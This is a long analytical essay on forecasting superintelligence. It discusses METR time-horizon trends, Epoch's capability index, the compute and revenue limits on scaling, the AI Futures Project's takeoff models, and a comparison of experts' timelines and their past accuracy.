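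METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

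This is faster than even well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can measure progress only for a while. Weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it cannot show how much better one strong model is than another. The ECI avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Todd counted 37 of them in spring 2026.

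The method is item-response theory, which can also compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that covers only maths. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

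where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A model two units more able has an 88% chance, and one two units less able has 12%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that took both tests.

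The abilities have no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on the maths benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Nothing on this scale marks the level of a human expert, let alone a superintelligence. It is also unclear whether the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra is a smaller improvement than the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, and that claims that progress is exponential or has stalled need such a measure. Time horizons have the same problem. Growth from 5 to 10 hours and then to 20 is steady if we count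 doublings and accelerating if we count hours, and neither is obviously the right way to measure intelligence.

### The speed-up with reasoning models

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the maths index and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each measure and checked how well the curves predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months.

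Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models (with the time horizon on a logarithmic scale). Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several curves that keep getting steeper fitted almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

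Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that labs have not trained for such conditions. The comparison also had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of maths and programming, where RLVR works best, so Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

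Part of the time-horizon speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models went through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a modest gain in ability would have lengthened the horizon a great deal. This can't explain the speed-up in the ECI, which doesn't use human times. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

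The faster pace might also be temporary. Labs at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it a lot without raising the total much. If it took 1% of the training budget, a lab could multiply it by 50 and raise the total by only 49%, but multiplying it by 50 again would make the new total 17 times larger. Once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Some people expected this to slow progress during 2026, but November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown.

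The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another reason to doubt that progress keeps accelerating. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, he pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends had each become about twice as steep once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case its speed-up is not evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research, the cause METR thought most important when it studied the company. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so it would need to have scaled up the training some months later, which is plausible. Even if nostalgebraist is right, both companies are still progressing at the faster rate.

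### From a working week to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the number of doublings needed to reach that is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6$$

Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, this takes until the summer of 2028 if the doubling time is four months, and until about the end of 2029 if it is seven months.

Requiring a higher success rate adds more time. Todd estimated Mythos's time horizon at 40 hours for a 50% success rate, but only six hours for an 80% success rate.

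| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, at 50% success | 5.6 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 hours, at 80% success | 8.4 | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the rate. The largest starting-point error that ErnestScribbler considered, a true horizon 2.3 times shorter, would move the date by only five months at the faster rate.

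Growth might also outpace both columns. Todd reports that many people expect this because a model that can plan and correct itself for several weeks should be able to do so for several months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A commenter on Todd's essay had come to doubt the reasoning behind such forecasts, arguing that it would also imply that a junior programmer who could build a major feature in a few weeks would be about as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years, which is not how programmers develop.

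### What a year-long horizon would show

A 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year. METR gives its human testers self-contained tasks with clear instructions, so the testers are more like new hires or freelancers. Employees who know the project much better often finish the same task sooner. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program cannot score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

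METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but superintelligence, as defined here, requires AI to match the best experts. A longer horizon shows that AI can complete larger pieces of work to the required standard, but a program that passes its tests may still be far from the best anyone could write.

The measure also covers only a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Suppose a field's horizon is a thousandth of software's, 2.4 minutes instead of 40 hours. Even if it improved as fast as software, it would need ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take 3.3 years if each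 doubling took four months, or 5.8 years if each took seven. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" includes the fields that are behind, so the software trend gives too early a date unless they catch up.

In mathematics, at the other extreme, AI has solved problems that occupied specialists for decades. In a loose sense, then, it has for some time been able to do tasks that would take a person more than a working year, although thousands of agents shared some of that work. The same generation of models still falls short at ordinary office tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at Epoch, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

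METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness is relevant to the indirect route to superintelligence as well as the direct one.

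In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) claims that the horizons greatly overstate what AI does in practice, even in AI research. Naam compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. Growing from there to a working year would take 13.3 doublings, which is 4.4 years if each doubling takes four months and 7.8 years if each takes seven. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the usual forecasts predict, which would make even those estimates too short.

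Critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong basis for inferring horizons, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies in the data. If they are right, the gap could be smaller. Staff may also give AI poorly explained requests that a human colleague would ask them to clarify. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain away entirely, and METR's warnings about messy work would lead us to expect a gap in this direction.

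### Logarithmic returns and growing inputs

A common argument against near-term superintelligence is that a model's ability grows only with the logarithm of the data and computing power put into it, so each further gain of the same size requires, say, ten times as much as the last. Pretraining does show steeply diminishing returns. By the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in data removes a little under half of the remaining error that comes from having too little data.

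But if inputs grow exponentially, logarithmic returns produce steady progress. Let C be computing power and k the efficiency with which a lab uses it. If ability is

$$I = a + b\ln(kC)$$

and C quadruples every year, ability rises by b ln 4 every year from compute alone. If better methods also triple k every year, the yearly gain is b ln 12, which is 1.8 times as large. Fourfold growth is not far-fetched, since Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated that compute had historically grown three to four times a year.

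Whether returns look poor also depends on the measure. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the growth in compute. The same progress is therefore roughly proportional to compute when measured in hours, but grows only with the logarithm of compute when measured by the logarithm of those hours. As with the success rates per step discussed earlier, a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

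Recent data on pretraining also show no sign of returns running out. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on held-out text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This could be another one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research improvements and unused computing power took effect almost at once. gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the best explanation so far. It fits the abrupt change better than gradual help from AI researchers would, and it implies that the rapid fall will end once OpenAI has caught up.

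Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls need not show up in other measures, and according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which loss does not measure.

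The more serious limit is money. Todd puts the historical fall in the price of computing power at about 30% a year, although the price rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. If a lab quadruples its compute each year while the price falls by 30%, its costs rise 2.8-fold. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $8 billion in two years, which the largest companies could afford, and nearly $4 trillion in eight. Revenue has been growing fast enough to pay for the early part of this increase. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue (leaving out Google's) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. No company's revenue can grow at that rate for eight years. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling each year, progress would continue at 44% of its earlier pace by the formula above. It would probably be slower still, because finding more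 efficient methods also takes computing power. Over the next two years, inputs can therefore keep growing much as they have, but sustaining the trend for eight years would require efficiency to improve faster than it has so far.

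## Forecasts of superintelligence compared

Predicting a date for superintelligence from a trend requires assumptions about how long the trend will last and what level of ability counts as superintelligence. Forecasters differ on both, and the main forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. Some of this range comes from forecasting different milestones, but forecasters also disagree about what would happen once AI could do AI research.

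### Who expects what, and when

Many forecasts changed in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. They named METR's report as their main reason.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to the hundreds of recent results in mathematics. He was previously known for arguing that AI would take off slowly.

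Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect major milestones soon. The Free Press Journal reported Demis Hassabis's forecast in October, and Digg reported Shane Legg's in November. The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. The institute had polled experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May.

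| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's finding |
| Christiano | 16 November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | METR's finding, mathematics |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Accelerating research |
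| Patel | November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Mathematics |
| Legg | 25 November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | AI research close to full automation |
| Erdil | 27 November | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Weak evidence for a software-only explosion |
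| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | The same |
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | – |
| Panel of experts | April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | – |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047 | – |

Some prominent sceptics reject the early dates without offering their own. Tadepalli thinks AI that matches top experts at virtually everything is unlikely by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus's recent comments on GPT-6 Astra concern how robust its abilities are.

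### Forecasts of different events

Legg has used "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. A system could reach that level while top experts in many fields still outperformed it. Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20% are therefore compatible.

Hassabis's milestone is more demanding in one respect. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which would require the kind of conceptual invention that Toby Ord says AI has not shown. Christiano's milestone is also higher than superintelligence as defined at the start, because he means AI so far ahead that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it.

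The panels' milestone sets a lower standard of skill, the 90th percentile, but requires AI to meet it in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which AI lags can delay the date by years. Wording alone can also change the forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

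The forecasts also make different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date on that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should give it a 37.5% chance overall. The panels' medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they don't reflect doubts about whether it will.

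Christiano and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they appear to. His one-in-three chance covers 12 months, while the project's forecast covers nearly 14. If the risk is the same every month, his figure becomes about 37% over the longer period. That is at the low end of the project's range, and his milestone is more demanding.

### From faster coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on a model with 33 adjustable parameters. Some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are guesses, so the project runs many simulations with different values. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a lab uses four times as much computing power, and its software needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute is eight times as large.

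The first stage is the automation of coding, which ends with the automated coder. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and engineers concentrate on the rest. Researchers can then program experiments faster, but they still need chips to run them, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only to a point.

In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the lab replaces each researcher whom AI surpasses. At first AI surpasses only the weakest researchers, so the lab's average taste rises slowly. It rises much faster once AI is better than nearly everyone, and the stage ends with the SAR.

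In the third stage, AI improves AI without people. The efficiency of the software, S, grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta} R$$

where R is research effort (taste multiplied by the rate of experiments) and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Suppose the rate of experiments stays fixed, and each doubling of S brings m doublings of taste. R is then proportional to S^m, so the growth rate is

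$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If m is larger than β, progress keeps speeding up even if the lab adds no chips. If m is smaller, progress slows down unless the lab adds chips.

With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the model gave a 38% chance of such a self-sustaining acceleration. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. Superintelligence could still arrive in those simulations because the lab kept adding computing power. The median simulation took about five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence.

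Lifland's own estimate for that step was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland shortened his estimate mainly because the model leaves out AI's possible effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These published forecasts therefore combine the model's output with the forecasters' judgement about what it omits.

The model simulates how good AI is at AI research, then converts this into general ability with a formula that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls very rough. This conversion is the model's weakest step and the one that matters most for superintelligence. The simulation contains no clinical trials, private company records or customers, so it cannot test whether a superhuman researcher would soon produce a superhuman doctor or manager. Tadepalli objects to the assumption that it would.

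### The assumption that moves the date most

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing a single parameter in the original model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That model bases its prediction on METR's time horizon, and the parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

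A simplified calculation shows why this matters so much. Kokotajlo once assumed that an automated coder would need a three-year horizon at 80% success, which is about ten doublings from six hours. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time is:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| The same time | 3.3 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 5.3 years |
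| 20% more time than the last | 8.7 years |

Data from the first few doublings can hardly distinguish these cases. The required horizon is also uncertain. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, he cut his estimate of it from three years to one in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the project preferred a method that depends less on this parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how many times faster AI makes software engineers, U, and assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the doubling time is D, the automated coder arrives after

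$$D \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{coder}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the automated coder is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away and would arrive in May 2028. If the current speed-up were instead 4x, the average from Anthropic's staff survey, the date would be September 2027. If it were 1.2x, the top of the range METR measured in a controlled trial, the date would be May 2029.

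The project also tried extrapolating from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The three forecasters also reached different conclusions with the same model. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, compared with April 2030 for Kokotajlo.

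Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters and chose cautious assumptions. AI never automates all of AI research in this model, and human labour on the remaining tasks limits the speed, so automating 99% of the tasks makes research at most 100 times faster. The median simulation still reached 99% automation in 2032. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model does not forecast when superintelligence would arrive.

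### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The project therefore tried several ways of predicting the SAR from the new evidence:

| Method | Predicted arrival of the SAR |
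|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

When the project also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the full model's date moved later.

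The five methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If AI has helped Anthropic less than METR thinks, several of these forecasts will have to change at once.

A result that was very unlikely under a model can have three explanations. The world may have followed one of the model's rarer paths, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be too high. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure deals with the first. Lifland and colleagues examined the second but reached no strong conclusion about where their model had gone wrong. The third is a serious possibility, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of progress as low as 1.3 times the old one. The November forecast is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, though the evidence is a good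 reason to move towards earlier dates.

### The premises that divide the forecasters

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event by the same date, so their disagreement is not due to different milestones. In their debate, hosted by Patel, Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data could keep improving itself by using both more efficiently, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. He put its probability over the next three years at 10–20%.

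Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. He expects research to then accelerate greatly, and weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly". He and Erdil disagree about the second half of premise 5, that automated research leads to broader systems. Kokotajlo thinks that half also makes premise 4 true.

Their predictions for 2027 differ enough to be informative. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right about the games, that would still be strong evidence that AI can learn unfamiliar tasks, but it wouldn't be much evidence of how quickly AI can improve itself.

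Tadepalli doubts a different part of premise 5, that automating AI research would lead to expertise in fields where data are hard to collect. Lifland gives the same worry some weight, and moved his August forecast later partly because of possible data shortages.

Patel's date depended on premise 4. He says he had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He now expects automated researchers to solve this problem. If they don't, his old reason for a later date still applies.

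Mowshowitz broadly accepts the route the AI Futures Project describes and disagrees only slightly about its speed (premise 6). He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR appeared by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Christiano also differs from the project mostly on speed.

Marcus's doubts about robustness concern premise 2 as it applies to work without clear answers. Legg's forecast differs mainly in its milestone, and Hassabis's depends on a strong reading of premise 3. We cannot attribute the panels' medians to one premise, since each median combines forecasts that people made for different reasons. None of these forecasters relies on denying that models have a great deal of knowledge.

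### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasters' past accuracy is some guide to whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

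| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
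| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium problem (AI researchers) | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

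Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected the fast progress since 2024 to slow towards the older trend. He also misread small gains in low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 50% to about 67%.

The record supports taking early dates seriously, but it does not directly test forecasts of superintelligence. Most of the large errors concern mathematics, programming and revenue, and someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics has not necessarily underestimated its progress towards running a clinical trial. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP so far. The errors are also connected, since the unexpected success of reasoning models would make many forecasts too low at once.

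Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check turned out to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected about four times. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate AI on easily checked software tasks without underestimating it on other software work.

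### How well the early forecasters did

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, the project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

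This is a good record compared with most others, though an average can hide large differences. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion. In the early grading, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted value. In November, after METR's report, the project judged the same speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in less than a year probably reflects poor measurement as well as faster progress. In the scenario, China also concentrates its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the project has seen no sign of this.

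Sceptical forecasts can fail in the same way. Early in 2025 Rafael Harth argued on LessWrong that superintelligence within ten years remained unlikely, despite the new reasoning models. He thought AI had become excellent at generating thoughts but was still poor at assessing them, which limited how many steps it could reason through in sequence. He expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. Extrapolating from the previous year's progress, he got a date about 15 years away.

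A commenter replied that the length of task AI could do, then about an hour in software, was doubling every four to six months. Harth thought such steady doubling implausible. METR's measured horizon has since risen from one hour to about 40 in 19 months, doubling roughly every three and a half months, although the one-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. AI has also completed proofs with far more steps than Harth's account suggests.

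Harth's reasoning about speed was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics and software. His forecast covered a decade, so it is still unresolved. He had also put maths problems in the easiest category, and thought it harder to build new concepts on earlier ones, as people have done over centuries. He said two or three years might be enough to show whether reasoning in sequence was a single trick that would then improve quickly. The evidence as of 2026 points much more towards yes than he expected.

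### Whether forecasters update too readily

Tadepalli calls the recent changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's report had made them feel physically ill, although evidence on the other side, such as Google DeepMind's return to the frontier, arrived at about the same time. Before that report, forecasters thought rapid acceleration was unlikely. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

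There is a simple standard for judging this charge. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

$$P_{\text{now}} = \sum_i \Pr(\text{evidence}_i)\, P_{\text{after evidence } i}$$

Forecasters who can predict which way new evidence will move their estimate should move it now. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next update to shorten his timelines somewhat, partly because of private information. By this standard, he should have shortened them immediately.

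But in December 2025 the project pushed its median for full coding automation back by three to five years, mostly because it corrected its model, which had ignored the growing difficulty of software research and the need for computing power in experiments. In April, August and November 2026 it moved its dates earlier. If each of these three moves had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the run is weak evidence of bias. Honest forecasters should also keep moving their dates earlier if superintelligence really is close.

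Mowshowitz instead thinks many people reacted strongly in November because they had reacted too little before, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier statements should already have changed their views. He also worries that some now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. The same person could make both mistakes, by ignoring evidence for months and then giving too much weight to the report they finally notice.

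### What a sceptic can still claim

Williams describes a "responsible" scepticism about three claims for the next few years: that AI will automate its own development and so progress dramatically faster, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best people, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Sceptics of this kind accept that AI has progressed fast. They do not treat models as mere autocomplete, predict that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something machines cannot reproduce.

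One of Williams's reasons is that crazy-sounding things rarely happen. Believers predict the largest and fastest change in history, so they need unusually strong evidence. This is a sound reason to start with a low probability, which should then rise as supporting evidence comes in. Suppose someone in 2023 gave superintelligence by 2030 a 2% chance, and has since seen evidence that is ten times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by then as if it won't. They should now give it about 17%. Williams notes that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. By contrast, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

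Williams thinks a sceptic can still reasonably argue that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that its effects will arrive more gradually. He knows of no argument that proves these claims, so he says sceptics must allow that the believers might be right. Erdil, for example, doubts the central mechanism of the early forecasts and expects full automation 13 years later than Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, yet he gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.
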